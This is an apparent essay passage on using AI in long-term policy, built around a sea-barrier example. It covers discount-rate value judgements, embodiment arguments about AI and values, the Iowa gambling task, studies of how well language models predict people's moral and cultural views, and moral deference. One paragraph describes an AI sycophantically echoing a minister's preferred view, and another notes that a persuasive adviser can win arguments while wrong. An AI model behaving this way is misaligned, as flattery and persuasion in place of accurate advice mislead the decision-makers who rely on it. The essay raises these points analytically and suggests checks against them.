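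A defender of Jeffrey can say that the analyst should also assign a probability to the reading being real. If it is equally likely to be real or faulty, the chance of the flood is 0.7. AI makes this defence more practical, because it can easily rerun an analysis under hundreds of such choices. But somebody still has to decide which choices are worth a rerun and when to stop looking for more, and the harm a mistake would do is a good reason to look harder.

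According to Dressel, many specialists now reject value-free science, some because they think it is impossible and others because they think it is a bad ideal, but Dressel questions whether inductive risk refutes it in principle. While philosophers continue to debate this, a minister can still ask for probabilities instead of verdicts, and for the estimate with and without the 1911 reading.

### Values in the damage estimate

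The figure of 100 billion also contains value judgements. In *Discounting for climate change*, Greaves points out several in the standard method, which measures wellbeing by what people consume. The method ignores the interests of other species and any value nature has apart from its usefulness to people. If the barrier would destroy a tidal marsh, such an analysis might count the lost fishing income but not the harm to birds.

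The standard method also treats everyone alive at the same time as equally rich. If η is 1, losing 1,000 is three times as bad for someone on a third of the average income as for someone on the average. But a simple total of the damage counts the loss of an expensive house more heavily than the loss of a cheap one, so a flood in a rich port would look worse than one that left more people homeless in a poor fishing district.

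The method takes the number of future people as given, but a barrier could lead more people to settle and raise families on the coast. This raises the harder question of whether extra people with good lives make the outcome better, or whether only the wellbeing of those who would exist anyway matters. That is an ethical question, which forecasting the coastal population can't settle.

Someone must also put a monetary value on catastrophe. Suppose the loss consists of 75 billion in property and 5,000 deaths, valued at 5 million each. Doubling the value of a life raises the total from 100 billion to 125 billion. At a discount rate of 2%, the barrier's expected benefit under the officials' forecast is then 10.35 billion, so even they should build it.

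Very large losses need separate treatment because the discount rate compares only small changes. If η is 2, losing half of one's consumption is twice as bad as the usual calculation implies, since each further loss hurts more than the one before. If η is 1 or more, the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the model can't assign a finite harm to complete ruin until somebody sets a minimum. *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review* notes that η usually also represents how much society dislikes risk. A person who is very cautious about disasters but unconcerned about inequality can't express both views through one η.

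### Listing and varying the judgements

Rudner concluded that scientists become more objective by being precise about the value judgements they make. Officials can do this by listing the value judgements in the analysis, varying each one within a range that informed people defend, and reporting which changes reverse the recommendation.

The table does this for the barrier, with amounts in billions. It starts from a δ of 0.1%, an η of 1 and growth of 1.9%, which together give a discount rate of 2%. Growth is a factual assumption, included for comparison.

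| Change | Expected benefit at 0.6 | Expected benefit at 0.8 | Cost | Forecasts that favour building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 11.0 | 10 | Only the AI's |
| δ of zero | 9.1 | 12.2 | 10 | Only the AI's |
| δ of 0.5% | 5.6 | 7.5 | 10 | Neither |
| η of 1.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 10 | Neither |
| Price of a life doubled | 10.35 | 13.8 | 10 | Both |
| Lost marsh valued at 1.5 billion | 8.3 | 11.0 | 11.5 | Neither |
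| Growth of 1.3% | 14.9 | 19.9 | 10 | Both |

The minister can ignore the argument over whether δ should be zero or 0.1%, because it doesn't affect the decision here. She does need to decide whether it should be 0.5%, the median in Drupp's survey, and whether η should be 1.4, the average among both economists and philosophers. Valuing the marsh at 1.5 billion is enough to stop the barrier, though the marsh is easy to overlook in a project of this size.

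Changing one judgement at a time can be misleading. Doubling the price of a life makes both forecasts favour the barrier, while counting the marsh makes neither favour it. With both changes, only the AI's forecast favours the barrier, which was also the result before any changes. An AI can search the combinations of judgements for the smallest change that reverses the result. Officials should set the range for each judgement before they see the results, so that nobody can widen a range to get the answer they prefer. People who disagree about the policy should be able to add to the list of judgements, since an AI or a ministry may leave out a judgement it doesn't recognise as one.

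They can also test whether the AI's list is complete by telling it to use a discount rate of 5.5%. If it still recommends the barrier, it has either made a mistake or counted a benefit that isn't on the list. A useful report would tell the minister that, with the other starting assumptions unchanged, she should build the barrier at any discount rate below about 2.1% if she accepts the AI's forecast, or below about 1.8% if she accepts the officials'.

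## Whether values depend on bodily and cultural life

A minister who has listed the value judgements in the sea barrier analysis still has to make them. She could ask the AI what the tidal marsh is worth and how much a flood in the next century should count. Critics think she should not accept its answers, because values come from bodily needs and a shared way of life, and an AI has neither.

This objection combines four claims that would rule out different uses of AI. As an *adviser*, the AI tells the minister what fishing families say about the marsh and how each option would affect them. It makes a *judgement* when it proposes a figure for how much the marsh ought to count and she adopts it. It has *authority* when its figure applies whether or not she agrees.

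| Claim | What it would rule out if true |
|---|---|
| Only a being with a body and needs can have values | AI judgement, if a judge must hold the values it applies |
| Only such a being can fully understand values | AI judgement, and any advice that needs full understanding |
| People make and revise values by living in a culture | AI authority over aims that may need revising, and AI judgement on new moral questions |
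| Only those who bear the consequences may set the aims | AI authority, however good the AI's judgement |

### Values and survival

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that values began with the need to stay alive. An organism constantly rebuilds itself and dies if it stops, so some conditions are good for it and others are bad. Unlike a river in a drought, a thirsty animal looks for water. Natural selection gave organisms internal signals that warn them before a mistake can kill them, such as the bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. Humans also have concepts, feelings and social norms, which let them choose goals of their own.

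A language model has nothing comparable at stake. It produces answers for other people, and if the power fails, it stops. Heylighen concludes that it has "acquired preferences" from human text and feedback, but no inherent values. In Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio similarly says that a robot's computer is not at risk of dying as long as it has electricity.

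This is a plausible account of where human values came from, but it doesn't prove that values can't arise in any other way. Whether an AI has values also depends on how they are defined. Heylighen begins by defining values as "systematic preferences", and an AI that consistently ranks a safe town above a cheap one has those. But on his account, the AI's ranking doesn't come from any need of its own.

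An AI adviser may not need values of its own. The executor of a will has to know what the dead person wanted, but doesn't have to want it too. An AI advising on coastal policy could likewise report residents' values without sharing them. Heylighen himself says that language models imitate human value judgements "with remarkable fidelity" when a situation is described in text, though how well they know people's values still needs to be measured. The claim that only living beings can have values therefore doesn't rule out AI advice, and it rules out AI judgement only if a judge must personally hold the values it applies.

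The lack of a stake creates another problem. Heylighen notes that AI systems are selected for pleasing their users, which tends to make them sycophantic. If the minister wants the barrier, an AI may repeat her own view of the marsh with better arguments, whereas an official who cared about the marsh might resist. She can check for sycophancy by asking the AI twice, hinting once that she wants the barrier and once that she doesn't.

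Some researchers would give machines needs of their own. Man and Damasio's *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019) proposed robots that regulate their own condition as living bodies do, and might therefore come to care about their actions. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) suggests that robust alignment might emerge only in something that experiences the conditions of embodied life.

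Heylighen argues that natural selection made organisms selfish because they compete for resources, and he finds it reassuring that AI has no such history. His argument is a reason to avoid giving AI survival needs, and for policy advice this seems the safer position. A machine that needed electricity to survive would have an interest in energy policy, and a minister would have to treat its advice on power stations as cautiously as a power company's.

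### Skill and judgement

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that people notice what is relevant because they have bodies, needs and purposes. In later work with his brother Stuart, he used the example of driving. A learner changes gear at a set speed, while an experienced driver feels the engine labouring and responds without thinking of a rule. A programmer who tried to write such skills down as rules would need further rules for when each one applied, and then rules for applying those.

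This was a powerful argument against the AI of the time, which followed rules that people had written. Language models learn from examples instead, and Heylighen thinks they absorb a sense of what is relevant from human text. If so, that sense comes from people who have needs, and it is probably weakest where people have written little, as with signs of a sick marsh that local fishers recognise but have never had to explain.

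In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist mostly by restating what users typed and asking for more. Heylighen recounts that Weizenbaum was surprised when some users became attached to it and asked to talk to it in private. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum distinguished calculation from judgement. A computer can find the option that scores best on a given measure, but choosing the measure takes judgement, which people develop through human experience. He also argued that people should keep some decisions from computers even if computers could make them. This is an objection to AI's authority, not its ability, so no improvement in AI could refute it.

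Brian Cantwell Smith drew a similar distinction in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). *Reckoning* is skilled calculation with representations, such as maps or records. *Judgement* also requires a commitment to the world they represent, and responsibility for getting it right. Suppose the housing register lists 4,000 homes that the barrier will protect, but the council demolished half of them last year. A system that only reckons will use the register's figure, while an official with judgement will want to know whether the homes are still there, because she cares about the homes themselves. Smith thought that existing methods of building AI would not produce judgement, but he did not argue that it requires flesh or that no machine could ever have it.

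Part of this question can be tested. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, describe wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that analysis can't solve, for instance because the values involved can't be put on one scale. A wise person recognises the limits of her knowledge, looks for other perspectives and balances competing interests. Johnson and colleagues argue that AI is weak at this. It often invents an answer instead of admitting ignorance, and it misjudges the strength of its evidence. But they suggest ways to train and test AI for wisdom, so they treat the weakness as one developers might fix.

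Such training might not make an AI care about the homes. But a minister who wants advice mainly needs the AI to check the register reliably, which she can test by planting errors in it. Smith's argument is stronger against giving an AI authority, because nobody would be left to catch the errors that the AI had no reason to look for.

### Understanding lives one has not led

*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that concepts such as harm and assault presuppose a subject with a body that can be harmed. This is true of the victim. It doesn't follow that whoever judges the harm must have a body too, although having one probably helps.

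*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues that a system can't assign value to anything unless its symbols are connected to things in its environment, but that this connection doesn't require a body. However, the paper treats emotion, consciousness and the ability to create new goals as features of human intelligence that intelligence in general doesn't require. Critics think values depend on these features, so the paper doesn't answer much of their case. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) argues that embodiment is necessary for understanding what it means to be human, but not for intelligence in general.

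An obvious reply is that people learn about lives they have never led. A male obstetrician hasn't given birth, and a judge without children may decide custody cases. They rely on what other people say and write, as an AI does. A critic can answer that the obstetrician has at least been in pain, so he can connect a patient's words to something he has felt, while an AI can connect them only to other words. That is a good answer, and it may well show that an AI's understanding can never be complete.

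But an AI's incomplete understanding matters to a policy only if it changes the AI's advice. If people who lost their homes to a flood find nothing wrong or missing in the AI's account of their experience, it is hard to see how any remaining gap in its understanding could mislead the minister. Officials should therefore show such accounts to flood survivors before relying on them.

Officials can learn about lives unlike their own, which weakens another reply from defenders of AI, that officials know little about many of the people they govern. A minister from a rich inland town may never have met a marsh fisher, but she can visit the village and come back with a different view of what the marsh is worth. The government can also draw on other people's experience, and it can ask the fishers themselves.

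The minister and the AI are on more even terms when considering people who will live a century from now, since neither can meet them. Johnson and colleagues add the difficulty that some outcomes change what people want. A generation that grows up behind a sea wall may not miss the marsh, or may come to love the wall. No one can tell which of these preferences to plan for just from having a body today.

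The claim about full understanding may be true, but it doesn't rule out AI advice. It is a reason to distrust AI judgement when a decision depends on what an experience feels like, especially if the people who have had it find it hard to describe.

### The Iowa gambling task

According to Damasio's *somatic marker hypothesis*, bodily feelings help people make decisions. When someone considers an option, the body, or the brain's simulation of the body, produces a feeling shaped by past outcomes. The feeling marks the option as good or bad, so the person can drop bad options and reason about the rest.

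*The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) describes a patient known as EVR, who lost part of his frontal lobes because of a brain tumour. He matched or outperformed other people on many reasoning tests, and his knowledge of social life was intact. Yet he couldn't plan ahead, and he chose unsuitable friends and business partners. He and similar patients also had trouble feeling emotion, and Damasio suspected this was why they decided badly. If Damasio was right, critics might argue that an AI, like these patients, could know all the relevant facts and still decide badly because no option felt better than another.

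Damasio's group at the University of Iowa tested the idea with a card game. A player receives $2,000 in play money and picks 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. Every card wins money, but some also carry a loss. The player isn't told how the decks differ.

| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in every ten cards | Result over ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
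| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

*Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997) compared ten healthy people with six patients who had frontal damage like EVR's. The researchers regularly interrupted the game to ask what the players knew. The healthy players began to sweat slightly more before choosing from the bad decks and to favour the good ones, apparently before they could explain why. The patients did not develop this anticipatory sweating, and half of them kept choosing badly even after they had worked out which decks were bad.

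Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, doubted that the healthy players had been acting on unconscious feelings. The Iowa researchers had asked open questions, such as what the players knew about the game, whereas Maia and McClelland asked 20 students to rate each deck and estimate what it paid. The students could identify good decks at least as early as they began choosing them. The sweating could therefore have resulted from what players already knew.

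The sweating might also reflect the size of the stakes. In a 2002 version of the game, the good decks had the larger wins and losses. Players still preferred those decks, but sweated more before choosing from them. Deck B pays out nine times before its first loss, so the patients may have done poorly simply because they struggled to abandon a deck that started well. When other researchers rearranged the cards to remove this early advantage, patients with similar damage did about as well as healthy players.

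Studies of people whose brains receive less feedback from the body are more direct tests of the hypothesis. Dunn and colleagues report that six patients with a disease that stops automatic bodily responses did better at the game than healthy people. Patients with spinal cord injuries at the neck did no worse than healthy people. Supporters can say that other signals still reached the brain, perhaps from the face or through hormones, or that the brain simulated the missing ones. Dunn and colleagues object that these explanations make the hypothesis very hard to disprove.

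Replying to Maia and McClelland in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) said their central claim was that emotional signals assist thinking, whether or not people are conscious of them. This claim is easier to defend, but it makes the hypothesis harder to distinguish from other accounts of decision-making.

The link between sweating and good choices is also fairly weak. *Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) combined 15 studies of healthy people and found a correlation of 0.22 between anticipatory sweating and success at the game, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. In eight studies that compared sweating before good and bad decks, the effect was only 0.10. Both figures may be too high, because studies that find an effect are more likely to get published.

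None of this shows that emotion is irrelevant to decisions. Dunn and colleagues found reasonable evidence that the brain regions Damasio identified are involved in decision-making. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* rejects an important role for bodily responses but still treats emotion as a serious subject in the study of decisions. The evidence is weakest for the claim that matters most here, that emotion's role in decisions requires a body.

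Even if Damasio is right, the game is a poor model of long-term policy. Players learn from the results of up to 100 choices in one sitting, while a minister will never see how her barrier performs in a century. Her feelings about it come from other experiences, which may have little to do with floods. Maia and McClelland also point out that every loss in the game comes with the card that causes it, so it doesn't test how people weigh distant consequences.

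The patients who identified the bad decks played badly themselves, but they would have been useful advisers to another player. If an AI did resemble them, the minister would have a reason not to let it decide alone, but could still learn from its analysis.

### Feelings about distant people

Feelings are also a poor guide to the interests of people who are numerous or far away. In the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to save migratory birds from drowning in ponds of oil. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. One explanation is that people pictured a single oil-covered bird whatever the number. Survey answers about imaginary payments are imperfect evidence, since some people may have been expressing general support for wildlife. But it would be worrying if a minister were no more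 moved by a flood that threatened 200,000 people than by one that threatened 2,000.

An AI has the advantage that it can easily account for how many people a policy affects, but that number doesn't determine how much each person should count. Someone who corrects her feelings to reflect the number of people affected is relying on another value, that each life matters equally, which may have grown out of sympathy for people she knew. The failures of feeling are therefore evidence against trusting it on long-term policy, but they don't refute the claim that values began with feeling.

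Ignoring feelings is also risky. Suppose the cheapest way to protect a city is to flood a village that the government once promised to defend. The calculation may favour this even though everyone in the room feels it is wrong. Their discomfort could be prejudice or habit, but it could also be a response to the broken promise, which nobody included in the analysis. Officials can treat a strong feeling as a reason to check their analysis for a missing value judgement.

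Having feelings doesn't guarantee that people will use them well. Damasio told Nautilus that consciousness gives people the power to behave well or badly. So a minister's ability to care about the village isn't evidence that she will.

### Values made in a culture

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *After Virtue* (1981) that people learn what is worth wanting by taking part in shared practices. He imagined a child who plays chess only because an adult offers her sweets. As long as she wants only the sweets, she has every reason to cheat if she can. If she comes to enjoy the skill and imagination that chess demands, cheating would defeat her purpose. She could not have fully appreciated that skill and imagination before she learned to play. In the barrier case, an analysis that compensates fishers for lost income may miss what they value in fishing.

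MacIntyre also thought that a living tradition includes a continuing argument about what its own goods are. Johnson and colleagues describe something similar on a smaller scale, where cultures pass down rules of thumb that conflict, such as "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost", and people have to learn which one fits the situation. Text can teach an AI the rules and many examples of their use, but a community also changes its rules as it lives with the results.

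The philosopher Shannon Vallor makes a related objection in *The AI Mirror* (2024). She compares AI systems to mirrors because they reflect patterns in what people have already said and done, including the habits that caused many of our present problems. A society that took its aims from AI could therefore repeat its past when it needs to change.

The Dutch plan for the Eastern Scheldt estuary shows how values can change during a long project. The government first intended to close the estuary with a solid dam. Fishers and conservationists protested, and in the 1970s the government chose a barrier with gates that normally stay open, which preserved the tides and the shellfish beds. An AI trained on the official documents of the 1950s would probably have recommended the dam. It might have been right about what most people wanted then but missed what they came to want after arguing about it.

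Vallor's comparison has limits, because the written record contains dissent as well as majority opinion. A model trained on it can repeat the protesters' arguments, combine old ideas in new ways and show that a government protects one estuary while destroying another like it. If people consider these arguments and change their minds, the AI has contributed to a change in values, but the people have made the change for reasons they accept. They have not done so if the ministry adopts the AI's new weight for the marsh merely because the AI produced it.

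A deeper disagreement concerns what happens when people revise their values. Those who would hand decisions to morally reflective AIs can say that moral progress is a kind of discovery. The abolition of slavery, for example, corrected a terrible mistake that a better reasoner might have corrected sooner. If so, culture is an imperfect way to find moral truths, and AI might become a better one. MacIntyre's account, however, suggests that some goods exist only within a shared way of life, so nobody can work them out from outside it.

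Both views seem right about some cases. Slavery was wrong whether or not slaveholders had finished arguing about it, but the place of fishing in a coastal town's future depends heavily on what its residents want the town to become. Long-term policies often involve both kinds of question, and a minister has more reason to welcome an AI's judgement on the first kind than the second.

The claim about culture withstands these replies better than the claims about having or understanding values. It is compatible with taking AI advice, including advice that criticises the culture, but it counts against relying on AI judgement where people have yet to work out what they want. It also gives a strong reason not to grant an AI lasting authority over a policy's aims, because people could then change their values without being able to change the policy. Updating the AI would help only if the people affected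 controlled the update, since a developer who controlled it would be setting the aims.

### Bearing the consequences

Taken literally, the claim that only those who bear the consequences may set the aims would disqualify the minister as well as the AI, because she won't live to face the flood. It would leave the decision to people who haven't been born.

A looser version would require whoever sets the aims to bear some of the consequences. Today's taxpayers would pay the 10 billion and today's fishers would lose the marsh, while the AI would bear neither consequence. This version still counts against AI authority, but it allows the AI to give advice, and even to propose a weight for the marsh that the people setting the aims are free to reject. Whether having a stake gives anyone a right to decide is a question of legitimacy.

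People sometimes defend the claim on the practical ground that decision-makers are more careful when they will suffer from their mistakes. That is plausible for a farmer choosing seed, but much less so for a century-long policy, because officials can take credit when a project opens and will not live to suffer the harm if it fails decades later.

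## Testing how well an AI knows people's values

A minister could use an AI that knows what residents value, even if the AI has no values of its own. Researchers test for this knowledge by asking a model to predict how a specified group will judge something, or by comparing its answers with surveys from many countries. In a third kind of test, readers rate an AI's moral advice against an expert's. This test is meant to show whether the advice is good, which is harder to establish.

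### Predicting a group's judgements

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the early work from the ETHICS benchmark to a model called Delphi. ETHICS, from 2020, tested whether models could predict people's responses to moral dilemmas. Delphi learned from 1.75 million human judgements and handled small changes of context better, but most of the judgements came from educated Americans doing paid online tasks.

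The best recent test covers everyday manners more than morality. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 cases, such as laughing at a job interview. Each of 555 Americans rated 50 cases from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and GPT-4.5 estimated the average rating for every case. Its estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, closer than any participant's own ratings were to the average. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were each closer than at least 96% of participants, even with their estimates rounded to whole numbers.

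The comparison favours the AI because it predicted the average rating, while people gave their own views. Suppose half of a group rates bringing a dog on a bus at 3 and the other half rates it at 9. Everyone is three points from the average of 6, but a model that answers 6 is exactly right, even though nobody holds that view. Strimling and colleagues argue that people who rate appropriateness are estimating a shared standard. That is reasonable for belching in church, but less so for destroying a marsh to build a sea barrier, where people disagree about the standard itself. A fairer test would ask people to predict the average too.

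The models also made some odd mistakes. Participants rated reading in church 6.43 on average, probably because they thought of hymns and prayers, while GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73. The four models tended to err in the same direction (their errors had correlations of 0.29 to 0.60), so a second AI is only a partial check on the first.

A model can also predict a verdict correctly but be wrong about the people involved. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) compared five models with people on whistleblowing cases. The models made moral judgements similar to people's but attributed different motives. So an AI could correctly predict that a village will oppose the barrier and still give the minister the wrong explanation.

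### Matching surveys across countries

The World Values Survey has asked people in more than 90 countries about religion, family, politics and work since 1981. Researchers often summarise its results on a map with two scales. One runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from concern with physical and economic security to self-expression, which means concern with tolerance, participation and quality of life.

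In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked four models to estimate how people in 40 countries would answer ten of the survey's questions. The models were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus. Their estimates placed countries 0.15 to 0.24 units from their latest surveyed position, on a map where the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre. When the researchers named no country, the error was 0.49 to 0.62, so the models were using what they knew about each country.

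The four models were much less accurate about how values change. In the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the typical model estimate captured only 45% to 68% of the movement. Six other countries had reversed direction, and the models reproduced the reversal in four of 24 cases. Telling a model which year to describe barely affected its accuracy.

Daryani and colleagues also report that the models' answers about a country were on average 4.5 to 7 years behind its latest survey. This figure probably overstates the lag. They dated each answer by finding the past survey closest to it. Since an answer can't be matched to a survey later than the latest one, even random errors would make a model look out of date. The finding that models understate change doesn't have this problem.

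How an official words the question also matters. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 101 survey questions for 13 combinations of country and language. It measured the gap between a model's answer and the real responses on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling GPT-5.4 which country its user came from reduced the gap only from 0.343 to 0.336, while asking it to predict how a person from that country would answer reduced it to 0.270. Asking for a prediction also worked best for Gemini and Qwen, but Claude improved only slightly whichever way the prompt mentioned the country.

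Part of the remaining gap comes from the method, because each model gave a single answer to each question. If a country splits 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question, even the best answer leaves a gap of 0.4. But the models did worst on trust in institutions and on democracy, where errors are a problem for long-term policy. For example, whether coastal residents accept a barrier may depend on whether they trust the state to maintain it for a century.

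### Which failures newer models have fixed

Early models leaned heavily towards the views of rich Western countries. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an evaluation of five GPT models whose values resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, whatever country the prompt named. Daryani and colleagues found that naming the country now helps a great deal. Writing in the local language is no substitute. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that using the local language could steer models significantly towards a country's opinions, but in Wedgwood's newer test it moved three of the four models slightly further from those opinions.

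Some of the bias remains. Three of the four models in Daryani's study overestimated how much countries value self-expression, and four of the five countries with the largest errors were in East and Southeast Asia. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than the average person does, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. An AI with that bias could underrate a fishing village's objection that rests on loyalty to a way of life. The tests can also be biased, since Strimling's participants came from an online recruitment platform and may not resemble people who rarely go online.

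Models also tend to flatten disagreement. In the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare, people preferred to spare the law-abiding by a margin of 0.4, roughly a 70–30 split. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* found a margin of 0.8 for most GPT-4o models, closer to 90–10. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) measures such errors by comparing the share of people who call an action acceptable with the share of a model's answers that do:

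Gap = |human share − model share|

If 60% of residents accept the barrier but the model, playing a resident, accepts it in 98 of 100 runs, the gap is 0.38. A partial remedy is to ask the model what percentage of residents would accept the barrier, instead of having it play a resident 100 times. Daryani and colleagues used this method because earlier research had found it more accurate. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) still describes a trade-off between matching a culture and preserving the diversity of its answers.

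Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral answers could change when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found the opposite problem in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which responded too little when researchers reworded moral scenarios in ways that changed people's ratings. Asking for percentages seems to make models less sensitive to trivial changes. Daryani and colleagues cite correlations above 0.96 between percentage answers to differently worded prompts. But these correlations don't show whether models respond enough to changes that matter to people, because a model that ignored every change of wording would also be very consistent.

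Nobody has data on the values of people not yet born, and better models cannot supply it. The World Values Survey covers less than half a century, while the barrier's main benefit would come in 100 years. An AI can describe what people in 2126 may want, but we have nothing to check its description against. Models understate the changes that surveys have already recorded, which gives us some reason to suspect that they would also describe future people as too much like us.

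### Advice that readers rate

Moral advice needs a different kind of test because there is no survey result to match. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by people, without telling them which was which. The human texts came from undergraduates, so they were fairly easy to compete with. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a stronger competitor, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. Readers rated the AI's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his.

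The most careful of these studies also asked specialists. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared GPT-4's advice with Appiah's on 20 dilemmas from his column, all published after the model's release. The 187 raters included members of the public, business students, academics and clergy. The raters found the two sources about equally useful, and they chose the AI 57% of the time when they had to pick one without knowing the source. The specialists chose it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them were asked to choose, so that figure could easily be due to chance.

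Meincke and colleagues then tested 642 people to see how much the source mattered.

| What participants saw | Share of choices favouring the AI |
|---|---|
| Only the dilemma | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | 53.7% |

The first increase may be partly due to a change in the question. The first group said whom they would rather ask, while the others said which advice was more useful. The difference between the last two rows is better evidence of prejudice against AI, because those participants answered the same question about the same advice.

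None of this establishes that GPT-4 knows what is right. Readers may simply reward good writing, as *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues in a reply to Aharoni and colleagues. Meincke's team reduced the difference in style by giving GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's prose to imitate, but they accept that they did not separate the quality of the advice from the smoothness of the writing. Researchers could test this by having the AI write polished arguments for conclusions that the specialists reject. If readers rated those just as highly, the ratings would be little evidence of whether advice is right.

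The models also give conflicting answers. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* asked two OpenAI models 1,000 times each whether to push a man off a footbridge to save others. GPT-4o never answered yes, while o1-mini answered yes 40% of the time. Both could have written answers that readers admired. These models are old now, and their successors may agree more, but agreement wouldn't prove them right.

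Matching an expert also has limits. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts. The program could only approximate its trainer, and could not learn from two trainers who disagreed. Modern models learn from many people who disagree, but this training doesn't establish which of those people are right.

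### Taking an adviser's moral word

Even if an AI turned out to be a reliable moral adviser, the minister might still wonder whether she should take its word. *Moral deference* means accepting a moral claim because someone else asserts it. She would be deferring if her only reason for believing that destroying the marsh is wrong was that the AI told her so.

Most people would take an engineer's word about tides but find it odd to defer to someone else on a moral question. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that moral deference seems suspicious because it resembles deferring to someone no better placed to judge than oneself. If so, the suspicion should fade when an adviser is clearly better, but in the ratings, AI was roughly level with one columnist.

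The philosopher Alison Hills argues that people have strong reasons not to defer on moral questions, though she allows for exceptions. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) discusses several explanations, including that people should use their own moral understanding. Someone with this understanding grasps why an action is wrong, so they can explain the judgement and apply it to a new case. A minister who takes the AI's word doesn't know whether the marsh matters because of its birds, its fishers or an old promise, so if engineers propose moving the barrier two kilometres, she will have to ask the AI again.

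The blog post *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) accepts that testimony gives at best knowledge, not understanding. It argues that this makes deference less than ideal but does not show that anyone would do better to ignore a reliable adviser.

Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, goes further, arguing that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, and so must sometimes defer to someone more likely to be right. Suppose the minister judges yes-or-no moral questions correctly 70% of the time and her adviser 90%. Ignoring the adviser triples her chance of a wrong decision, from 10% to 30%. If their mistakes are independent, the adviser is right in about 79% of their disagreements. Other people would bear the extra risk if she insisted on working out the answer herself. In *Moral Deference*, his summary of the argument, Enoch calls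 deferring in such cases admirable and sometimes "morally required".

Enoch's argument is convincing if the minister knows that the adviser is more reliable, but nobody has the correct answers needed to calculate that 90%. She could look at past disagreements and count how often she later adopted the AI's view. That count would be worthless if the AI had persuaded her, since a persuasive adviser can win arguments even when it is wrong. A better test would be to record the AI's verdicts without showing her, let her think the cases through with other people, and then compare her conclusions with the AI's.

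Acting for the public strengthens the arguments both for and against deferring to an AI. A minister, unlike a private person, owes residents an explanation for her decisions, and "the AI said so" gives them nothing to examine or dispute. But she also puts more people at risk if she relies on her own judgment and is wrong, and they have little reason to care whether the experience improves her moral understanding.

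The minister can often avoid the choice by asking the AI for its reasons. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can produce understanding when it is cooperative instead of purely deferential. If the AI explains why the marsh matters, she can restate the reason, apply it to the new site and put it to critics. If she still disagrees with an adviser that has a good sealed record, Enoch's argument gives her a reason to delay or choose a reversible option.

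### A test plan for the sea barrier

Suppose a ministry wants to know how people would judge 200 versions of the barrier, with different heights, gates, compensation and effects on the marsh. It could survey residents about 20 of them, see how well an AI predicts the results, and use the AI for the other 180 only if its predictions are accurate.

The survey should cover fishing families, households in the flood zone and taxpayers elsewhere as separate groups. A random sample of 400 from each gives a margin of error of about five percentage points, and the ministry can ask every fishing family if there are fewer than that. For each version, the AI predicts the percentage of each group that would find it acceptable, before anyone publishes the answers. The measure is the gap between that prediction and the survey result. The ministry should fix its limits in advance, perhaps like these:

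| Check | Result that would disqualify the AI |
|---|---|
| Accuracy for each group | An average gap above 10 percentage points for any group |
| Comparison with simpler methods | No better than officials' guesses, or than using the overall average for every group |
| Harmless rewording | Predictions move by more than 5 points when the options change order |
| Changes that matter to people | Predictions stay put when a new detail, such as lost fishing rights, moves the survey result by more than 10 points |
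| Change over time | Worse at predicting the change between two past local surveys than assuming no change |

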